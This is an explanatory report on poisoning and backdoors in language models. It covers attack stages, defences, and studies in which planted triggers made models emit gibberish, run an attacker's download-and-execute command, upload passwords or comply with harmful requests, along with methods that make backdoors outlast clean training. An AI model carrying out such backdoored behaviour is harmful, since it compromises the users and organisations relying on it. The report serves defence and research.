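# Why defences against model poisoning and backdoors are hard to deploy

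## How a model is poisoned and where a defence can act

Model poisoning is the corruption of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before anyone uses it. An attacker can tamper with the training data, interfere with the training process, or directly change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding assistant, a language model that writes and completes code. The assistant writes sound code unless a file contains the name of one particular project, in which case it writes code with a security flaw that an attacker knows how to exploit. A planted behaviour like this is called a backdoor. It appears only when a particular word, pattern or situation, called the trigger, is present. In this example, the trigger is the project's name.

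*You Autocomplete Me* (2020) describes an attack that makes code-completion models, among them OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, suggest insecure code. The attacker adds files to the public code from which these models learn. The files contain features typical of a particular repository or developer, so that the insecure suggestions appear for that target.

Model poisoning, as the term is used here, includes data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds or alters training data. Other sources define it more narrowly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call an attack data poisoning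 if the attacker supplies bad data and the victim trains the model, and model poisoning if the attacker trains the model and hands it over. The wider sense is more useful for discussing defence, because a company that installs a poisoned coding assistant has the same faulty weights whichever route the attacker took, and usually cannot find out which it was.

### What sets a backdoor apart

Some poisoning attacks make the whole system worse instead of planting a backdoor. The earliest attacks, against a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008, were of this kind. Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, call such attacks indiscriminate and illustrate them with a classifier that learns from pictures of dogs labelled "parrot" and parrots labelled "dog". A coding assistant damaged in this way would write poor code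 for everybody. This would be bad for its owner but easy to notice, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance figures usually reveal such damage.

Other attacks change the model's behaviour only on certain inputs and leave its general performance intact. A targeted attack makes the model err on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, such as one particular photograph of a dog. A backdoor works on any input that contains the attacker's trigger. In the picture example, the trigger is a yellow sticker, and the model labels any dog with the sticker as a parrot. The first published backdoor experiment, in 2017, made a traffic-sign classifier mistake stop signs with a sticker for speed-limit signs.

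Poisoning differs from an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves training alone and adjusts the input until an unpoisoned model misreads it. With language models, the common version of evasion is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a comment in a source file might tell a coding assistant to weaken a password check. Deleting the comment ends that attack, but a backdoor is stored in the model's weights and is present in every copy of them.

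The two overlap at the moment of use, since somebody has to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only kind that requires control of both the training data and the later input. This is true of the sticker but doubtful for the project name. Fendley and colleagues allow for an attacker who never touches the victim's inputs, because the inputs the attacker cares about already contain the feature that acts as the trigger. Programmers on the targeted project type its name themselves. A defence that relies on catching an outsider inserting a trigger would therefore miss the attack on the coding assistant.

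### Why an ordinary test misses it

Researchers describe a backdoor mainly by two measures, both of which the attacker wants to be high. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. For a picture classifier, clean performance is accuracy. Fendley and colleagues extend it to a set of measures. A coding assistant would need such a set because its code may run correctly and still be insecure.

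The table below uses invented numbers. A tester gives 10,000 prompts to a clean assistant and to a backdoored one, and none of the prompts contains the project name. The second row shows what would happen if the tester knew the name and tried it.

| Test | Clean assistant | Backdoored assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary prompts: sound code | 9,206 (92.1%) | 9,200 (92.0%) |
| 1,000 prompts with the project name: attacker's flaw appears | 8 (0.8%) | 960 (96.0%) |

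A buyer sees only the first row, the assistant's clean performance, which anyone with access can measure. The difference of six prompts in that row is well within chance variation, because at a pass rate of 92% the score on 10,000 prompts has a standard deviation of about 27. The second row, the attack success rate, is decisive, but only someone who knows or has guessed the trigger can measure it.

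A random test is likely to miss the project's name. Suppose that one prompt in a million, across all users of the assistant, mentions the project. The chance that 10,000 randomly drawn prompts contain no mention of it is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. For a 95% chance of including the name even once, the tester would need about three million prompts, and the single bad answer would then be among roughly 240,000 ordinary failures. It would not stand out from them either. *You Autocomplete Me* notes that insecure suggestions are not rare among the top few that a code-completion model offers, so one flawed line is poor evidence of an attack.

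Backdoor triggers are rare by design. Vassilev and colleagues include rarity in their definition of a trojan, another word for the hidden modification in a backdoored model, because a trigger that came up often would spoil normal performance and make users suspicious. But a trigger that is rare overall can be common among the people it targets. The project name appears in one in a million of the prompts the assistant's maker sees, but in perhaps half of those from the team under attack.

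### The life of a model

Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative AI, more than with older systems, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. The people who could tamper with a model therefore seldom work in the same organisation as those who could check it.

A model can first be poisoned during data collection. Developers gather text and code from the open web, so anyone who can publish a page or a code repository can try to get material into the training data. Large datasets are often lists of links, and an attacker may buy a listed web domain that has lapsed and change what it serves. Both the dataset's compiler and the model's developer can check the data at this stage. The publisher can also release a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each file so that downloaders can compare it with what they receive.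 A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher computed the hash, but not that the file was harmless to begin with.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a very large body of text. Poison already in the data takes effect here, and attackers also have more direct ways to tamper with the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, discusses insiders with legitimate access and intruders on rented computing platforms. The developer has to do almost all the checking. Outsiders rarely know even what data was used, since few makers of large models publish the details.

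In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant using examples, preferences and rewards. The datasets are smaller and so easier to read through, but they may draw on many human contributors, any of whom could submit bad entries. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list poisoned instructions and unsafe preference data among the weak points of this stage. Clean post-training may also not remove poison introduced earlier. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining data survived clean post-training with examples, preferences and rewards.

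The developer may then publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. A digital signature guards against this substitution, but not if the original publisher poisoned the model or unknowingly released one that someone else had poisoned. Publication lets more people check the model, but weights are hard to read. Programmers can audit open-source software line by line, whereas Vassilev and colleagues doubt that organisations can find a vulnerability in a model's weights in the same way. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, customers can examine only the model's answers.

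Many companies adapt a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. A supplier of fine-tuning data or add-on weights could tamper with what it supplies. The company can check its own data and the weights it holds, but not the data those weights were trained on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack that prepares the weights before release so that the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. Similarly, a model can appear benign at full numerical precision and turn harmful once the user compresses it, converting its weights to less precise numbers that run on cheaper hardware. A company that inspected its coding assistant on arrival would therefore have to inspect it again each time it fine-tuned or compressed the model.

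In the last stage, when the model is in use, operators with privileged access or whoever supplies updates can still swap or alter it. A system that keeps learning from its users is also exposed to poisoned data again. The company running the assistant can see prompts, answers and actions as they happen, but it usually knows little about the earlier stages.

### Four places to act

A defender can filter the training data, change the way training works, inspect or repair the finished model, or watch the model in use.

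Filtering removes suspect material before the model learns from it. Cina and colleagues explain that it usually relies on the premise that poisoned samples must differ from normal ones to shift what the model learns, so a search for outliers should find them. An attacker can make the samples less conspicuous, but this generally weakens their effect. For the coding assistant, a filter might look for clusters of near-identical files that pair an unusual name with a known type of flaw, although *You Autocomplete Me* warns that simple measures of code similarity are not enough.

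Defences that change training try to limit how much any one example can affect the model. One method caps the size of the adjustment that a single example can make to the weights. Another splits the data into separate portions, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Each poisoned file can change at most one vote, so a few poisoned files cannot overturn an answer that wins by a wide enough margin. This makes the method a certified defence, meaning there is a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given output. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data.

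Inspection examines the finished model. Some methods look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, while others try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method for pictures, searches for the smallest alteration that makes the classifier call a dog a parrot. In a clean model that alteration is spread over nearly the whole image, whereas in a backdoored one it is likely to be compact, like the sticker. The defender can then retrain the model on correctly labelled pictures that include the sticker, or remove the parts of the network that respond to it. Reese and colleagues say their programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from third parties and can see little or none of the training data.

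Defenders can monitor a model in use by screening its inputs for triggers or its outputs before they take effect. For example, a company could run a security scanner over all the code a coding assistant writes and deny the assistant permission to release software on its own. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that monitoring the deployed model's actions is the more practical defence because nobody can guarantee clean data. Such monitoring works without any knowledge of how the backdoor got in, but it has to run on every request and stops only the harms it can recognise.

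A defence needs a different kind of access at each place where it can act. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a longer survey by largely the same group as Cina and colleagues, lists four things a defender may or may not have: the training data, a separate set of clean data, control of the training procedure, and the model's parameters.

| Where the defence acts | What the defender needs | Who usually has it |
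|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data, sometimes also a trusted clean sample | Dataset compilers, model developers |
| Training process | The data and control of training | Model developers, companies that fine-tune (for their own stage only) |
| Finished model | The weights, often also a small clean sample | Model developers, anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Model in use | Inputs, outputs or actions | The organisation that runs the application |

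### What makes a defence deployable

A defence that works in a paper may still be useless to a company with a coding assistant. To be deployable, it has to catch attacks, rarely raise false alarms, preserve the model's performance on clean inputs, be affordable, and require only the access that the defender has.

A defence has to catch attacks by an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs around it. For instance, an attacker who expects Neural Cleanse can add correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Cina and colleagues found few poisoning studies that used adaptive attacks, and they say most defences address only one attack. A high detection rate against an earlier attack is therefore weaker evidence of a defence's effectiveness than it seems.

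False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare among the models a company might download. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, one of them backdoored, with a tool that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models (its false positive rate). The tool will flag about 50 clean models and, most likely, the backdoored one, so only about one alarm in fifty will be real. The harm from a false alarm depends on where the defence acts. A developer who wrongly discards one web page loses almost nothing, whereas a company that wrongly rejects a model may lose everything it spent on it. Reese and colleagues report that discarding a valuable model was often impractical even after a correct detection, which is partly why their programme began to work on repairing models.

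Repairing a model to remove a backdoor can also make the assistant worse at ordinary code. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* therefore includes the interests of legitimate users in the defender's goal. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to measure a defence on several such qualities at once, because a method that improves one and worsens another is not clearly an improvement. Access, by contrast, mostly determines whether a defence can be used at all. If the company rents its coding assistant over the internet, it has neither the data nor the weights, so it can act only at the last of the four places, however good the defences at the other three are.

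## Experiments on planting backdoors

How much a company needs these defences depends on how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor and whether the clean training that usually follows would remove it. Researchers have tested both on models small enough to train many times.

### How many documents an attacker needs

In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set this share at 0.1% for most of their attacks on large language models (LLMs). Since developers train larger models on more text, a fixed share makes the attack harder as models grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, roughly the length of two thousand novels.

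Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked instead whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The study came out in October and was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for data science and AI). The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents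 at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The planted backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary snippet of text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that gibberish is easy to measure and appears right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that writes insecure code appears reliably only after further training. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

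The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor was no weaker in the 13B model than in the 600M model, even though the 13B model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the 600M model and 0.00016% of the one for the 13B model.

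Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training and hardly at all on their share of the data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones required. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. At all three dataset sizes tested, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

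For these last runs they fitted a formula, s = (2/n)^(0.9^β), where s is the attack success rate, n the number of fine-tuning examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9).

In the formula, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the size of the dataset only through the logarithm of its logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore adds only about five poisoned examples, whatever the target success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same data. The number also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

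The study's main gap is that it did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survives realistic post-training, though its tests on the other backdoors suggest decay. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, at a speed that depended on how the poison was mixed in. When all the poisoned examples for Llama came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The study also simulated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. This brought the success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

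Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code or dropping safety rules. The company also doubts that the number of documents was the attacker's main obstacle. Getting a chosen page into a developer's training data is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

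### A backdoor that survived clean training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tests a more dangerous behaviour and follows it through to a finished agent, a model that acts on a computer by issuing commands. The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of the Chinese open-weight family Qwen3. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Later training, all of it clean, used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded for solving command-line tasks.

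The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time and so decide later what it does to the victim's machine. The more successful of the two triggers was any file path containing "anthropic". Users at the targeted company would type such paths themselves, as with the project name in the coding assistant example. The other trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

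The table gives the results for the file-path trigger, averaged over three training runs per size. In every column but the last, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 responses to it contained the attacker's command.

| Model | After pretraining | After examples | After preferences | After reinforcement learning | Single response, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
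| 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples raised the backdoor's success rate at every model size. A freshly pretrained model has not learned the conversation format in which the agent works, so it seldom produces the command there. The backdoor showed only after the clean examples taught the model that format. Preference training changed the success rate little, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly in the two smaller models.

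凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, repeated the 92.7% figure for the 4B model but warned that it is not the chance of seeing the command in a single run. If p is the chance that one response contains the command, and is the same for every prompt, the chance that the command appears at least once in 32 responses is 1 − (1 − p)^32. Setting this equal to 0.927 gives p = 0.079, or about 8% per response.

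The measured rate per response was much higher, at 50.9%, because the success rate varied between prompts. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance per response, practically all of them would have produced the command within 32 tries. About 7% never did, so other prompts must have produced it most of the time. Only the first success on a prompt counts towards the any-of-32 score, so uneven prompts need a higher average rate to reach the same score. The 8% is therefore the lowest rate per response compatible with 92.7%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* defends the any-of-32 measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for judging the danger to a company whose staff type such paths all day, but 50.9% is the right figure for comparison with studies that take one response per prompt.

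The results varied more than the headline suggests. The three 1.7B models had any-of-32 rates between 24% and 84%, although they were trained with the same kind and amount of poison. The 4B model had an any-of-32 rate of only 10.5%, and a per-response rate of 1.8%, when the trigger was the rare string.

The wording of the poison also mattered a lot. The figures above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a software change. When the researchers instead wrote sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, the 4B model's any-of-32 rate for file paths was 3.2%. They suggest that the model learns something like a fact from the prose, which nothing in later training contradicts, whereas it learns a habit from the sample conversations, which training on clean conversations overwrites.

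The exact trigger is also in some doubt. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up a machine, and the published sample includes a request to use a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a natural answer to such a request, although clean models never produced the attacker's version of it. The researchers checked for false firing on other command-line tasks and found the command in at most 0.06% of responses. They do not report testing the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path. The type of request may therefore be part of the trigger. If so, the backdoor would fire for more people than the attacker intended and be easier to notice.

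On ordinary measures the poisoned models looked normal. After pretraining, the 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one.

### Backdoors that clean training weakened or switched off

Clean training had nearly the opposite effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made four open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase followed them. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal, about 90 of 4,500 in a fine-tuning set of 24,500, gave a success rate above 90%.

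The researchers then gave the models clean preference training using two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a model to produce answers that score well with a separate reward model, which has learned to score answers from such pairs. After either method, the success rate was near zero for all four models.

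Sanderson and colleagues say that clean training deactivated the backdoor rather than erasing it, because poisoned preference data could bring it back. The PPO results support this better than the DPO results. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect alone, nor did the earlier fine-tuning poison, but together they restored the backdoor in the larger models, so some trace of it must have remained. With DPO, poisoned preference data was nearly enough by itself. In the 1.7B model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave 92.8% success without any earlier poison, while poisoning 1% of the pairs plus 0.5% of the refusal examples gave 100%. When the researchers ran a clean round of DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned round of PPO, the backdoor mostly did not return. This suggests that the fine-tuning poison would pose little threat to a developer whose preference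 data is clean.

Another paper from October 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, examines the case of a company that downloads a poisoned model and adapts it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into three open-weight coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor makes the agent upload a file of passwords and keys when it reads a particular comment in the code. To simulate the unsuspecting company, they then trained the models on clean programming tasks, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

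| Model | Before clean training | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases with one response each, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could also be due to chance. The worked examples removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. A company could not safely ignore a rate of 7%, because an attacker who can plant the comment once can usually plant it again.

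However, the 30B model solved 101 of 300 benchmark programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. Any buyer who ran that benchmark would have rejected the backdoored model, so its results are weak evidence about well-hidden backdoors.

### Why the results differ

These experiments are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. The next table lists the main cases, and its last column gives rates for single responses.

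| Study | Where the poison went in | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.1% | Gibberish | Examples, preferences | Up to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.1% | Complying with harmful requests | Examples, preferences | No measurable effect |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Switching to German | Examples of answering German in English | Near 0% |
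| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining, 0.1% | Running the attacker's script | Examples, preferences, reinforcement learning | 50.9% (4B, file paths) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning, about 90 examples | Complying with harmful requests | Preferences | Near 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 2,345 pairs of examples | Uploading passwords and keys | Examples, reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% |

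The stage at which the poison enters may partly explain why the agentic study, which poisoned pretraining, got a different result from Sanderson and colleagues, who poisoned fine-tuning. Other backdoors don't fit that pattern. The German backdoor and one of those that Zhang and colleagues tested were planted during pretraining and disappeared, while the password backdoor was planted during fine-tuning and partly survived. Nobody has yet tested how much the stage matters by planting the same behaviour at each stage, in equal amounts, and following it with the same clean training.

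The planted behaviour seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison, because they changed only the behaviour and kept the amount of poison, the models (600 million to 7 billion parameters) and the clean training the same. The gibberish backdoor, false beliefs planted without a trigger, and a backdoor that made the model repeat its confidential instructions all survived. The backdoor for harmful requests did not, in that the trigger made poisoned models no more unsafe than clean ones.

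That backdoor may have failed because it was too complex. The models were trained on relatively little text and often produced incoherent sentences when the trigger was present, so they may never have learned to give a coherent harmful answer. Or the clean training may have taught the opposite behaviour, since it included many examples of safe replies to harmful requests. The results of Sanderson and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their models readily gave harmful answers before preference training, which was also about harmlessness, and stopped afterwards. Souly and colleagues likewise removed the German backdoor with examples of almost exactly the opposite behaviour. In the agentic study, by contrast, little in the clean data would have contradicted the rule about file paths.

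An approximation by Zhan and colleagues shows why this should matter. Let L be the backdoor loss, a number that is low when the model is very likely to produce the planted response to the trigger. One step of clean training changes it to roughly

L_new ≈ L_old − η (g_backdoor · g_clean),

where η is the learning rate and each g is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the backdoor loss or the clean loss fastest. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, and each clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training leaves the backdoor alone. If they point the same way, it strengthens the backdoor. The formula describes a single small step, and the gradients shift as training goes on, so it cannot predict the outcome of thousands of steps.

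The starting value of L also matters. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one backdoored model that differed mainly in the strength of the backdoor, and gave them all the same clean training. Afterwards, the weakest version still had a success rate of 23%, and the strongest up to 95%. Backdoors with a success rate of 100% before clean training can therefore differ greatly in how well they last. An attacker who expects clean training can also prepare for it. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7B model, the backdoor still succeeded in 76% of triggered cases after clean training, compared with 20% without the preparation.

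A backdoor's strength probably depends partly on the amount of poison, and the agentic study used far more than the 250-document study. Its share of poisoned text, 0.1%, was some 600 times the share that the 13B model was trained on in the 250-document study. If Souly and colleagues are right that the share is irrelevant, the number of tokens is the fairer comparison, and the agentic study used about 240 times as many (100 million against 420,000).

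The agentic study includes a few runs with less poison. For the 4B model with the rare-string trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 short documents (about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250-document study) lowered the any-of-32 rate at the end of training from 20.0% to 1.4%, and the rate per response from 4% to 0.07%. With 250 documents, both rates were zero at all three model sizes. These were single training runs, and the documents were only about an eighth as long as those Souly and colleagues used. Still, experiments so far have shown that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, but not that they can make a finished agent run an attacker's command.

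It seems more plausible that a gibberish backdoor would survive with so little poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs survived both training on clean examples and preference training even when they poisoned only 0.001% of 100 billion tokens. That is a million tokens, little more than twice the number in the 250 documents.

Evidence on whether larger models are easier to backdoor is mixed. In the agentic study, the success rate rose steeply with size, from 13.1% to 92.7% on the any-of-32 measure. But when the researchers gave each size the same 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger, and a clean dataset in proportion to its size, the final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models. These were again single runs, but they show no steady rise with size, and neither do the results for Zhan and colleagues' three models. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study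 of deliberate safety training, did find that backdoors planted by fine-tuning lasted better in larger models.

### What nobody has tested on leading models

In these studies, the largest model that researchers poisoned from the start of pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and it never went through post-training. Among the models that went through both poisoned pretraining and post-training, the largest chatbot had 7 billion parameters and the largest agent had 4 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes leading models as orders of magnitude larger than its own and, extrapolating from three model sizes, predicts that they will be at least as vulnerable.

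How many documents an attacker would need depends heavily on whether a lasting backdoor takes a fixed number of them or a fixed share of the training data. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would be 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length used in the agentic study, and few attackers could place that many. If a fixed number is enough, the roughly 500,000 documents used to get the 92.7% result would do, and perhaps far fewer would. Souly and colleagues established that a fixed number is enough to plant simple behaviours, but for a harmful behaviour that has to outlast post-training, the evidence is a handful of single runs with conflicting results.

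The clean training in these studies was also modest. The agents in the pretraining study trained on 200 tasks during reinforcement learning. By contrast, Zhan and colleagues mention a commercial coding agent, Cursor's Composer 2, whose makers took a downloaded model and added more pretraining, a short round of training on examples and large-scale reinforcement learning. Many developers now also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Nobody knows whether that stage would dilute the poison or, if the favoured text contained some, concentrate it. The researchers in the agentic study also added their poison to a dataset others had already prepared, so it never had to pass a developer's filters.

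The planted behaviours were simple too. A model can learn to run one memorised command more easily than it can learn to write a security flaw that fits whatever program the user is working on, as the backdoored coding assistant would have to. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists this harder behaviour among the cases it leaves open. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test their own models by planting a few harmless backdoors in a large training run, with different amounts of poison, and seeing which still work at the end.

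## Incidents and exposed supply chains

The experiments show what an attacker could do, but it is harder to tell whether attackers do it, partly because lists of incidents mix attacks with research. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security think tank, presents four prominent "real-world" cases. In one, users pushed a chatbot into abusive behaviour in public. In another, a propaganda network published an enormous amount of text, with an uncertain effect on AI models. The other two were research: a 2018 experiment on models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and a 2023 study of web datasets in which the researchers did not alter the data.

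There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-weight model, according to *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code.

### Attacks that happened

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised two days later and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. The documented damage was the withdrawal of the product and public embarrassment for Microsoft.

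It is unclear whether users poisoned the training of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that appears in most histories of data poisoning. Many of its worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to repeat, which does not change the model's weights. Tay also gave offensive replies that nobody had dictated. It may have learned these from its conversations, as is usually assumed, but they could also have come from offensive material in Microsoft's initial data, or from a system that drew on recent messages without learning from them. Microsoft has not published enough about Tay's design to settle the question. Hershkovitz counts the case as poisoning because interaction with users quickly redirected the model's behaviour, which is true under any of these explanations. If the weights did change, this was indiscriminate poisoning of a model already in use, with no trigger and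 with effects that everyone could see.

The tampering is clearer at VirusTotal, a Google-owned service to which anyone can upload a suspicious file. Antivirus companies use the uploads to improve their detectors. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware and traced it to a batch of files that had arrived within a short time. According to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, the files had identical compilation times and shared between 74% and 98% of their code, because someone had generated them from one original with a tool that rewrites programs automatically. Many could not run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware, so the false samples did reach the data that detectors learn from. Nobody knows who made them or why, and the ATLAS entry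 records no ransomware that slipped through as a result.

Google has described similar attacks on Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users' reports. Elie Bursztein, who led the company's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that attackers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. One public case involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and that press reports had exaggerated the damage.

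None of these cases involved a known backdoor. In the VirusTotal and Gmail cases, attackers tried to distort what a detector learned, and the attacks were discovered because a sudden flood of samples or reports is easy to notice. A backdoor that needs a few hundred documents would not cause such a flood.

### Attempts whose effect is disputed

The Pravda network is a set of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, later estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the group inferred that their real audience might be AI systems.

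The Pravda network's effect on chatbots is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, wording each claim in three ways. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim. Later that year Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references were mostly in answers to questions that reputable sources had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the results to gaps in the available information and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

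The results differ partly because the questions were different. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to have spread, and one of its three wordings imitated a person who wanted the false story written up. Its figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

Neither figure shows that the network poisoned anything. Most of these chatbots could search the web, and a chatbot that cites a Pravda article has probably just retrieved it. Removing the site from the search results would solve that problem, but it would not remove a claim already in the model's weights. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off search and compare models trained with and without the network's articles. Hershkovitz writes only that the material may later enter training data or turn up through retrieval.

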